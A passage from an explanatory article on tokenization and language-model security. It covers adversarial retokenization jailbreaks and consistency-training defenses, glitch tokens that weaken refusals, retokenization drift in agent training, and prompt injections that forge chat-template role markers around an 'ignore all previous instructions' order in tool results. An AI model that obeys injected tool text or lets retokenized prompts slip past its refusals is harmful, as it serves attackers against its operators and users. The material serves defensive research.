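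In the third, an attacker added text to a user's harmless request, instructing the model to be offensive. Geh and colleagues tried 440 combinations of request, instruction and target response, and collected 64 answers for each. Retokenized instructions succeeded consistently more often than the same instructions in canonical form. The count missed some successes because the models often misspelled or censored the offensive words.

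Geh and colleagues blame the small scale of safety training. Pretraining uses so much data that a text's meaning carries over to its other tokenizations, but refusals may not carry over as well. They suggest that a full solution might require making safety part of pretraining.

### What a single split does

Later work indicates that a much shorter round of training can help. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, began with the smallest possible change, which splits one token into two. They measured how hard it then was for a base model, OLMo 2 7B, to predict a fixed continuation *y* from the tokens *t* before it:

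*f*(*t*) = −log *P*(*y* | *t*)

A higher value means the model gives the continuation a lower probability. Across 20 sentences there were 526 possible splits. The median split raised the value by 0.11, which makes the continuation about 10% less probable, and 39% of splits lowered the value. The largest increase came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a river carving a canyon. That split raised the value by 4.02, making the continuation about 56 times less probable.

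The damaging splits are hard to predict. Differences between sentences explained 18% of the variation, and adding seven features of the split, such as word frequency and the position of the cut, raised that only to 21%. An operator therefore couldn't simply list the dangerous splits.

Wolf and colleagues also applied up to 20 random splits in a row and repeated this 50 times for each of 16 sentences. Predictions got worse in every sentence, but at very different rates, so the same number of splits can be almost harmless in one text and very harmful in another. In nine sentences each further split tended to do more damage than the one before, and in four it tended to do less.

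### Retokenizing the answer or the prompt

An obvious remedy is to train the model on many tokenizations of each text. Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about this approach, one for text the model learns to write and one for text it only reads.

The first proposition starts from the fact that a token sequence *t* decodes to only one text *x*. The probability of the sequence is therefore the probability of the text times the probability of choosing that tokenization for it:

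*P*(*t*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*t* | *x*)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

−log *P*(*t*) = −log *P*(*x*) − log *P*(*t* | *x*)

If the training software picks the tokenization at random, the last term is on average at least the entropy of that choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. If the software picks among the four tokenizations of abab with equal probability, this adds at least log 4, or about 1.39, to the loss for the text itself. For *n* copies of ab, the minimum is *n* log 2. The model reaches this minimum only by matching the probabilities of the random choices, so it learns to write non-canonical tokens.

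Wolf and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. StochasTok, an existing method, randomly splits tokens in both the prompts and the answers. At its strongest setting, 42% of the tokens that the trained model wrote were non-canonical. When they retokenized only the prompts, the figure was below 0.1%.

In the second proposition, the answer keeps its canonical tokenization, so its tokenization adds no entropy. The software chooses the prompt's tokenization from the prompt alone, so the choice contains no information about the right answer. The lowest possible loss is therefore the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt's text, the same as in ordinary training. A model reaches it by giving the same answer probabilities for every tokenization of the prompt. Ordinary training never enforces this, because it shows the model only one tokenization of each text.

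This result is about the best possible model, so it doesn't guarantee that a real model will keep all its other abilities after limited training.

### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues turned the second proposition into a training method:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads a prompt in canonical form.
2. The model in training reads the same prompt in canonical form and in eight random retokenizations, which are on average 3.6 times as long.
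3. The software measures how far the model departs from the frozen copy. One version compares their probabilities for the next token throughout a sample answer, and another compares their internal states at the end of the prompt.
4. The model learns from the canonical prompt and the two retokenizations with the largest differences.

The method needs no labeled answers because it trains the model to match its own behavior on canonical prompts. The main run used 5,600 prompts, 1,547 of them harmful. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search against each trained model, using Geh and colleagues' method, on 200 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, on tests of mathematics and instruction following.

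| Training | Attack success rate | Safe requests refused | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | – | – |
| Frozen copy's answers, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok, mild setting | 20.5% | 10.8% | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency, next-token probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.3 | −4.6 |
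| Consistency, internal states | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.7 | −12.4 |

The model in the second row is a useful control because it was fine-tuned without retokenized prompts. It lost about as much accuracy as the one trained to match probabilities, so most of the latter's loss may come from fine-tuning itself. Smaller models lost more. Matching probabilities lowered Llama-3.2 3B's instruction-following score from 69.3% to 47.7%, and matching internal states lowered Gemma 3 4B's mathematics score from 74.5% to 20.4%.

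The protection didn't always extend to other attacks. BEAST, which appends an adversarial string, succeeded in 65.5% of attempts against the original OLMo 2. Matching internal states reduced the rate to 45.5%, but matching probabilities raised it to 81.6%. An operator who trains a model against retokenization should retest it against other attacks.

The absolute success rates are probably too high. Wolf and colleagues checked 56 answers from an earlier round that the automatic judge had marked unsafe, and only 39 complied with a harmful request. The rates were lower with a second judge, but the improvements were still large.

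### The missing refusal signal

To see what the attack does inside the model, Wolf and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal state. Using only canonical prompts, they trained one probe to separate harmful from benign prompts and another to identify the topic of a harmful prompt. They then applied both to 63 other harmful prompts in three forms.

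| Tokenization | Probe detects harm | Probe identifies topic |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%. Random retokenization damaged both the harm signal and the topic signal. The search then damaged the harm signal further without affecting the topic signal. The model apparently still represented the request's topic.

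The model could also still refuse. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 attacks that had worked and added the average difference between harmful and benign prompts to the model's internal state. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests and gave unsafe answers to 5%. A random change of the same size left 92.5% of the answers unsafe. The attack thus seems to keep the model's refusal mechanism from starting without damaging it.

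This helps explain why Wolf and colleagues had little success when they matched probabilities on benign prompts alone. Attack success fell only from 0.400 to 0.315, hardly better than the 0.325 for the control trained without retokenized prompts. The result is surprising because the training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final internal states for retokenized and canonical versions of harmful prompts.

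The distance is an average over thousands of dimensions, but refusal depends on only a few directions. On a benign prompt the frozen copy doesn't refuse, so a model that loses its refusal signal under retokenization can still match the copy perfectly, which leaves training no error to correct. Under attack, the probe detected harm in 33.3% of prompts after benign-only training, almost the same as before training, but in 92.1% after training on the mixture.

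Training only on harmful prompts doesn't work either, because the resulting model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions. Prompt variety also matters, at least when the method matches probabilities. Attack success on Llama-3.2 3B rose from 2.2% to 20.6% when training used an eighth as many prompts and eight times as many retokenizations of each.

### Who can choose the tokens

All these attacks require the attacker to control the token numbers. The candidate in the hiring example doesn't control them, because the assistant's software receives the CV as text and converts it into canonical tokens.

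Spelling mistakes also change the tokens. Eight random character substitutions in each harmful request raised OLMo 2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. Both forms of consistency training kept the rate at 1% or less, although neither had used misspelled prompts. This protection may be the method's most useful effect in practice, since any user can misspell words.

Several interfaces do accept token numbers:

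- vLLM's completions endpoint takes text or token numbers, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify.
- A separate vLLM endpoint takes a list of numbers from software that has already done the tokenizing, as vLLM's *Token Generation Client* demonstrates.
- llama.cpp's server accepts text, numbers or a mixture of both, according to another guide on Mintlify.
- OpenAI's *Create completion* allows token numbers on an older endpoint, but lists only three old models for it. OpenAI labels the endpoint "legacy" and has no plans to release new models on it. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives September 28, 2026 as the end date for all three models.

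An attacker with this kind of access can succeed with random retokenizations, without running a search or seeing the model's probabilities. Random retokenizations with 21 to 40 extra tokens got unsafe answers from OLMo 2 in 22.8% of attempts. As with altered templates, people who run an open model themselves gain little from this. The risk is greater for a company that lets the public send token numbers to an open model and relies on the model to refuse.

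Separate encoding depends on these interfaces, so removing them altogether would be a mistake. llama.cpp's *server : allow json array in prompt or content for direct token input* explains that the developers added the feature so that an application could insert special tokens itself and the server wouldn't have to look for them in text. An operator can accept token IDs from its own application and only text from everyone else.

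A service that must accept token numbers from customers can decode them to text and encode that text again. Geh and colleagues point out that this can lose information, because some tokens decode to the same text. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both decode to the letter q. This drawback is minor because the model still receives canonical tokens.

Role markers are a more serious concern. Decoding turns a typed marker back into characters, so the service has to re-encode customers' text with the search for special tokens switched off.

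### Retokenization drift

Software can also change a tokenization by accident, which causes trouble when developers train agents by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the trainer adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Most agent software exchanges text with the model, so the trainer has had to encode the saved text again, which can produce different tokens from the ones the model chose.

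Models sometimes write non-canonical tokens. In an example from vLLM, a model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer later encodes it as "HAV" and "ING". The trainer then adjusts the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose. vLLM calls this retokenization drift, and uses the term for two related problems as well:

- Software parses a tool call into a data structure and later writes it out again. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the model wrote a tool call without spaces after the commas and colons, and the chat template put them in. Some parsers even correct the model's mistakes, so training never penalizes them.
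- The programs that run and train the model may use different chat templates.

Drift also affects the tokens that stay the same. A model's probability for a token depends on everything before it, so if an earlier turn changes, the trainer calculates a different probability from the one the model used when it chose the token. Trainers can often correct for such differences token by token, but vLLM warns that this doesn't work here because the two sequences no longer match token for token.

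Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the solution to one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The software keeps a list of the tokens the model has read and written. It decodes a copy to find any tool call, runs the tool, encodes only the result and appends those tokens to the list. Appending them is safe because the join falls between two special tokens, which never merge with their neighbors.

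This works only if adding a tool result leaves the template's earlier output unchanged. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families and found that 18 met this condition. Qwen3's template failed because it removes an empty reasoning block once a turn is no longer the last, but changing one line fixed the problem.

A service can follow the rule and still re-encode customers' tokens for security, as long as it does so once, on arrival, and stores the result. But checks designed to detect drift don't detect attacks. LMSYS compares the stored tokens with a fresh rendering of the conversation, requiring the special tokens to match exactly but comparing everything between them as text to avoid false alarms about harmless differences. This check would pass every adversarial tokenization, because the text is the same, so a security check has to compare the token IDs.

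Storing tokens doesn't help when an agent rewrites its own history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In a task with tens of thousands of tokens, that can leave a few hundred to train on.

It is unclear how much harm drift does in practice. vLLM links it to unstable training, but neither LMSYS nor Hugging Face reports a comparison of training with and without it. Storing token numbers is still well justified because it adds little overhead and removes a known error. rLLM, another framework for training agents, also records the token numbers from the server and trains on them directly.

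## Tokens the model has barely been trained on

An under-trained token appeared so rarely in training that the model has hardly learned what it stands for. Many under-trained tokens are also glitch tokens, which a model may be unable even to repeat. Even when the tokenizer handles the text correctly and no attacker is involved, the model can respond as if it had received a different text. Recording the right token numbers doesn't prevent this.

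### How tokens miss out on training

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually from a smaller body of text. Byte-pair encoding merges whatever is frequent in that text, so a common string gets its own token even if the model's training data hardly contains it. A single file can be enough to produce such a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open code model, to individual documents. One very long token came from a document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Several Swiss German tokens came from one file of solutions to a word game.

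Four models that share two vocabularies show how much the mismatch matters. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary.

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's developers | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

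The models also differ in size and training, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, both vocabularies worked much worse in the model that borrowed them, which suggests that neither vocabulary was bad in itself.

The merging procedure also produces barely trained tokens, because it keeps every intermediate piece in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome". The tokenizer encodes the full username as the longer token, so the model receives the fragment's token only when someone writes "TheNitrome" without "Fan".

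Some tokens get no training because of configuration mistakes. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "unreachable". These tokens are harmless on a service that accepts only text, but a customer who can send token IDs directly can still send one.

### The discovery in 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident. They had grouped the GPT models' tokens by the similarity of their embeddings and were looking up the token nearest the center of each group. The same few strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up, though they had nothing to do with the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions,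 invented words and insults.

They then tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that ChatGPT couldn't repeat properly. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Most of the second group were pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the vocabulary came from scraped web content, including game logs and the back ends of online shops, and that the training data was selected more carefully. Land and Bartolo's results support this explanation. They confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

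### Finding them in the weights

Land and Bartolo's method has three steps. The first examines only the tokenizer. A program decodes each token to text and encodes that text again. If the result differs from the original token, the token is unreachable. Land and Bartolo set aside unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, because neither kind is suitable for automatic test prompts. They list special tokens separately.

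The second step is to check the embedding tables for signs that a token was barely trained. Most models have one table for reading tokens and another for predicting them. A token's vector in the input table changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from weight decay, a common procedure that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. An unused token's vector therefore stays near its small starting value or shrinks toward zero, so a short vector suggests that the token was rarely or never seen in training.

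Some models use a single table for both jobs. Every row then changes at every step, because training lowers the probability of all the tokens that don't come next. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that are known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and call the result *u*. For each token *i* with row *E*ᵢ, they calculate the cosine distance:

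*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*E*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*E*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

A value near zero means that the token's row points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

The third step tests the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious by putting each into repetitive prompts that would make a normal token almost certain to come next. It confirms a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

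OLMo's training data is public, so the method could be checked against actual token counts. The measures from the embedding tables closely tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest to the most common. Testing only the 2% of tokens ranked most likely to be under-trained found about nine-tenths of those found by testing the whole vocabulary.

Every model tested had under-trained tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Some of these figures are too low because of the cutoff for choosing candidates. For Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, so there were probably many more just outside the cutoff.

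Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, objected that patterns in the embeddings may not be the same in every model, and searched for uncertainty instead. They ask a model to repeat a token *t*, begin the reply for it, and calculate the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the model has learned the token, it puts nearly all the probability on the right answer, so the entropy is close to zero. An earlier version, *GlitchMiner* (2024), found higher average entropy for glitch tokens than for normal ones.

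The search starts from one token and takes its 32 nearest neighbors in the embedding table. It estimates their entropies from the gradient, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the one with the highest actual entropy. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model's most likely next token is wrong in three different prompts.

Across ten models from 2023 and 2024, the first 2,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked included 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method. GlitchMiner found far more in Llama-2 7B (532 against 186) but slightly fewer in Qwen2.5 7B (1,839 against 1,893). The embedding measures are still a sensible first pass because they need no prompts.

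### GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-5's weights, but the model uses the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family released in 2025. Anyone can therefore search gpt-oss's embedding table for tokens that look barely trained and try them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

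The gpt-oss table contains a group of very short vectors, as Land and Bartolo's account predicts. But it also contains phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites whose vectors are unusually long, which the account doesn't explain. In a test of 49 such entries, GPT-5 tried four times to translate each one and name its language. It got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4 was always right, so the phrases aren't hard to translate. A search for short vectors would have missed these phrases, which supports Wu and colleagues' case for testing behavior.

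Users have since reported similar phrases in the output of newer OpenAI models. In the forum thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, GPT-5.2 printed a function's name followed by lottery slogans instead of calling the function. At least one of the phrases was an entry that GPT-5 had never translated correctly. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes the same failure in a live product, where a tool for updating insurance records didn't run.

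Nobody in these threads established the cause. The vocabulary alone can't explain the failures, since they varied with other conditions. One user saw the phrases only in long conversations. Another, in *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, could no longer reproduce the problem after removing two settings, one of which limited tool calls. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, the phrases followed internal scheduling data that had leaked into the answer. It is also odd that a model writes such tokens at all, because training should make a token that is never the right answer extremely improbable.

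In their paper on the GlitchPatch repair method, Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing one user report for each. Neither report is good evidence. The title of the GPT-6 report describes an infinite loop of repeated tokens, which could have many causes.

The other report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, by a forum user called Hruss, involves a prompt made of ordinary words and punctuation rather than a rare token. The prompt introduces some text but ends before supplying it. Opus 5 often wrote the missing text itself, as if it were still the user's turn, and later maintained that the user had sent it. One commenter got this result in about 70% of attempts, while another failed in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things, which sent Opus 5 hundreds of test prompts, relays a suggestion that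 the model mistakes the user's turn for an unfinished one. If so, the model is confused about who is speaking rather than about what a token means.

### Why the counts differ so much

Estimates of how many glitch tokens a model has depend heavily on the test. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 both have vocabularies of 128,256 tokens, which makes the results for their 8B versions easy to compare:

| Test | Model | Tokens that failed |
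|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% in every prompt | Llama-3 8B | 556 |
| Wu and colleagues: wrong in all three repetition prompts | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,164 |
| Tang and colleagues: can't repeat the token | Llama-3.1 8B | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues: can't repeat or spell it | Llama-3.1 8B | 16,579 |
| Tang and colleagues: can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters | Llama-3.1 8B | 22,026 |

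The results differ partly because the first two tests examined only the 2,000 to 2,500 most suspicious tokens, while Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary. Their criterion for a glitch is also much easier to meet. A token counts if the model gets any one of the three tasks wrong once, and a repetition must match the original byte for byte. A fragment like "bsite" would fail if the model returned "website", even though the model had clearly learned which word it belonged to.

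Spelling and counting are also hard because a model never receives the letters in a token and has to learn them indirectly, from other text. It can train on a token often, use it correctly and still miscount its characters. Larger models also do better with the same vocabulary. Llama-3.1 70B failed on 15,878 tokens, while the 8B model failed on 22,026. The number of failures therefore probably reflects the model's general ability as well as how much training each token received.

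Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of every vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures mostly concern particular tokens. They also show that the same repair method ranks first without the counting test. This justifies using the broad definition to compare repairs, but doesn't show that the failing tokens are under-trained. Even with a single repetition prompt, Fan, Li and Li (2026) found in *GlitchCleaner* that 4,743 of 31,771 tokens failed in the chat version of Llama-2 7B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in Llama-2 7B.

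### Repairing tokens from outside the model

Tang and colleagues open with the example of a model in which the string "fortawesome" is a single glitch token. When a user asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. Adding a space after "fort" turned the text into normal tokens, and the model then correctly described an icon library. A hiring assistant built on this model might mistake "fortawesome" for a hobby if a web developer listed it as a skill on a CV.

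The space changed the tokens, so tokenizing the original string differently might work too. Because models tolerate many non-canonical tokenizations, Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its two component pieces separate.

The deletions did more harm than good, because the merging procedure also uses some glitch tokens as steps toward longer ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". After the deletion, it split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model failed the tests on it. In Llama-3.1 8B, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300 others, so the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. Deleting more rules to split tokens into smaller pieces broke even more normal tokens.

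GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and prepares a table of replacements in advance. For each glitch token, it does the following:

1. It lists the ways to spell the token using only tokens that passed all three tests. The pieces can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, not just from the token's own merge history.
2. It ranks these sequences by how often their pieces, and neighboring pairs of pieces, fail a few extra prompts. It keeps the best eight.
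3. It tries each of the eight in complete prompts. A sequence has to pass three checks, one for each task, and then gets a score from 12 more prompts.
4. The sequence with the highest score goes into the table if it scores above 0.05 and passes four further prompts. Otherwise the glitch token stays as it is.

The score weighs improvements against new failures and extra length:

*U* = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*m* − 0.02*d*/8

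Here *F* is the number of prompts that only the replacement passes, *R* is the number that only the original passes, *m* is the total number the original passes, and *d* is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original passes 4 of the 12 prompts, and a two-token replacement passes all but one, which the original passed. Then *F* is 8, *R* is 1, *m* is 4 and *d* is 1, which gives a score of about 0.16. The one new failure lowers the score as much as six improvements raise it, so the method strongly favors replacements that still pass every prompt the original passed.

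When the model is in use, a small program looks up each token number in the table after the tokenizer runs and swaps in the replacement, leaving the text unchanged. Operators have to make this swap after any step that decodes and re-encodes the text, since re-encoding would bring the glitch token back. A security check that rejects non-canonical tokens would have to run before the swap.

Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. On average, it repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The table compares GlitchPatch with three methods that work inside the model.

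| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | the model's internal activations | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | the tokens' embeddings | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | small added branches that only glitch tokens activate | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | the token numbers in the input | 85.10% |

These rates depend on who does the testing. Fan and colleagues reported repair rates of 86.88% for their own GlitchCleaner and 50.08% for GlitchProber, both well above the figures here. GlitchPatch might also do worse in someone else's test, though its final tests used different prompts from those used to select the replacements.

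Much of GlitchPatch's success comes from its choice of replacement. On three of the models, splitting every glitch token into its two component pieces without changing the merge rules repaired only 38% to 44% of them, compared with 85% to 89% for GlitchPatch. Some glitch tokens cannot be repaired because they are so short or unusual that the vocabulary has no other way to spell them. These made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

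Tang and colleagues also report that no normal token got worse. This follows from the design, because the program never changes the number of a normal token. In a more informative test, they asked the model about the words around a repaired token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The main drawback is that the table must be rebuilt whenever the model's weights change. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs.

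### Wrong names and identifiers

The evidence that glitch tokens make models unreliable is strong. Tang and colleagues put 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens from each of five models into three more realistic tasks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | Original tokens | With GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Give a relevant answer about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
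| Copy a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete a function that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The text is identical in both columns, so the improvement must come from the tokens. Without that comparison, the low scores in the first column could just mean that obscure names are hard.

Such errors matter most where one wrong character spoils the result, as with a customer number or a file name that a model passes to a tool. Tang and colleagues didn't test tool calls, but copying a sentence and reusing a function's name require the same skill. An operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the model, copy identifiers from the original record.

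Glitch tokens are much rarer in ordinary text than in the vocabulary. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one, although the figure for a programming test was 7.6%. GlitchPatch made a replacement in 489 cases, and in seven of them this changed whether the answer was right.

A hiring assistant that misreads a skill on a CV makes an ordinary mistake, but a glitch token in the operator's instructions could cause a control failure without any attacker. If an operator forbids a model to discuss a product whose name is a glitch token, the model might apply the rule to the wrong thing or to nothing. The results on names make this plausible, but Tang and colleagues didn't test such instructions. Operators can easily test for it by asking the model to repeat and explain every unusual name in their system message.

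### Harmful requests

The evidence for security failures is weaker. The most dramatic figures come from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same lead authors. It reports that glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms, and that the same tokens can work across model families, commercial services and moderation systems. Editing the tokens' embeddings with GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe behavior from 96.36% to 2.87%. Tang, Qi and colleagues disclosed the findings to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

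The GlitchPatch paper followed the same procedure on three models and got a much lower rate. Tang and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests per model.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original tokens | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
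| Average | 23.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

Differences in the models, the requests or the choice of tokens could each have contributed to the gap between 96.36% and 23.4%. Whatever the reason, the higher figure is a poor guide to what happens when a glitch token appears in a request by chance.

Tang and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the same requests without glitch tokens, so glitch tokens may not account for all of the 23.4%. But GlitchPatch changes only the tokenization, and it lowered the rate by 17 percentage points. This is decent evidence that glitch tokens weaken refusals in these three models, though not yet that they do so in the strongest models of 2026.

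Anyone who can enter text could try this attack, because the canonical tokenization of ordinary text can contain a glitch token. The adversarial tokenizations described earlier, by contrast, require control over the token numbers. A filter that checks the text finds nothing unusual beyond an odd word.

In the GlitchPatch test, the glitch token is in the user's own harmful request, so the result is a jailbreak, not a prompt injection. A glitch token is also unlikely to help an attacker hide an instruction in a CV, because the attacker needs the model to understand the instruction. It could still disrupt how the model handles the surrounding text. garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test, off by default, that uses 100 suspected glitch tokens. According to garak's documentation, these tokens make a model's performance less stable.

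## Models that judge who is speaking by style

A model can follow the wrong person's instructions even when every program before it has worked correctly, because models infer who is speaking partly from the style of the text. Suppose the hiring assistant puts the CV in a tool message and encodes it separately, so that nothing the candidate typed can become a special token. The token sequence then unambiguously marks the CV as tool output, but the model may still respond to a sentence in it as if the recruiter had written it.

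### Tool results that imitate a chat format

An attacker can imitate a change of speaker by copying a model's chat format into a document. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much this helps an attack. In the plain version, a tool result contains an order to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the attacker's own instruction. The forged version adds role markers to the same wording, so that the order looks like a system message and the instruction looks like a user message.

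Chang and colleagues ran both versions on two collections of simulated agent tasks. They used 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, in which an attacker tries to cause harm directly or steal data, and 389 from AgentDojo, covering Slack, travel booking and banking. The table shows attack success rates for six open models, with markers copied from each model's own template.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged |
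|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

Grok-2 hardly changed on InjecAgent, perhaps because its template gives attackers only a light separator and ordinary labels to copy. Llama-4's low rates on AgentDojo may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 22.8% of the ordinary tasks even without an attack.

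Forged markers made an even bigger difference when the attacker invented a whole conversation in which a user explains why the attacker's action is necessary and the assistant agrees to it. As plain text, this conversation succeeded in an average of 7.7% of InjecAgent cases, less often than the simple instruction. With forged markers, it succeeded in 52.3%.

Chang and colleagues also used markers from open models to test three closed models whose templates are secret. Qwen3's markers raised the InjecAgent rate from 9.6% to 31.7% for GPT-4o, from 2.3% to 29.8% for Grok-3 and from 1.4% to 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

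Warnings didn't solve the problem. One defense told the model to ignore any instructions in tool results, including those in chat format. On the two models that Chang and colleagues tested with such warnings, forged markers still succeeded more often than the plain attack did with no defense. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) found that prompt injections in general still often succeed against somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

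### Special tokens or ordinary text

Two failures could explain the ChatInject results. If the servers turned the typed markers into special tokens, the attacker's text had genuine role markers around it, and separate encoding would fix the problem. If the markers arrived as ordinary text, the tokenizers worked correctly and the models failed.

Chang and colleagues don't say which happened. They reached every model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, and each company may treat markers differently. Comparing token counts with and without a marker might have shown which it was, but they don't report doing so.

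Their other experiments give some clues. In one, they attacked models with markers from other models' templates. Most of these markers are probably not in the target model's vocabulary, so it would have received them as ordinary text. Some still worked well. Qwen3's rate on AgentDojo was 36.0% with gpt-oss's markers, about halfway between its rates with the plain attack and with its own markers. Llama-4's markers raised Kimi-K2's rate on InjecAgent from 15.6% to 40.4%.

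GLM-4.5 behaved quite differently on InjecAgent, where attacks using its own markers succeeded 57.2% of the time and attacks using any other model's markers succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. This pattern would result if its server converted only its own markers into special tokens, but the model could also have learned to respond to one particular spelling.

Chang and colleagues also randomly edited 10% of the characters in the forged template. The attack still worked better than the plain version on all three models tested. Altered markers can't match special tokens, so this again suggests that ordinary text can have an effect. But a 12-character marker has about a 28% chance of staying unedited, so some intact markers would have remained.

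In a third experiment, they replaced the characters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and success fell to roughly the level of the plain attack. This result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the lookalikes both change the ordinary tokens and prevent a match with the special ones.

Both failures probably contributed, to a degree that varied between models. Switching to separate encoding should therefore make these attacks less effective but not stop them.

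### Role probes

To study what happens inside the model, Ye and colleagues needed a way to measure which role it assigns to a piece of text. They couldn't simply train a classifier on ordinary conversations. User messages have user markers around them and also sound like users, so the classifier might learn to detect either. They instead trained what they call role probes on text that has no natural speaker:

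1. They took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
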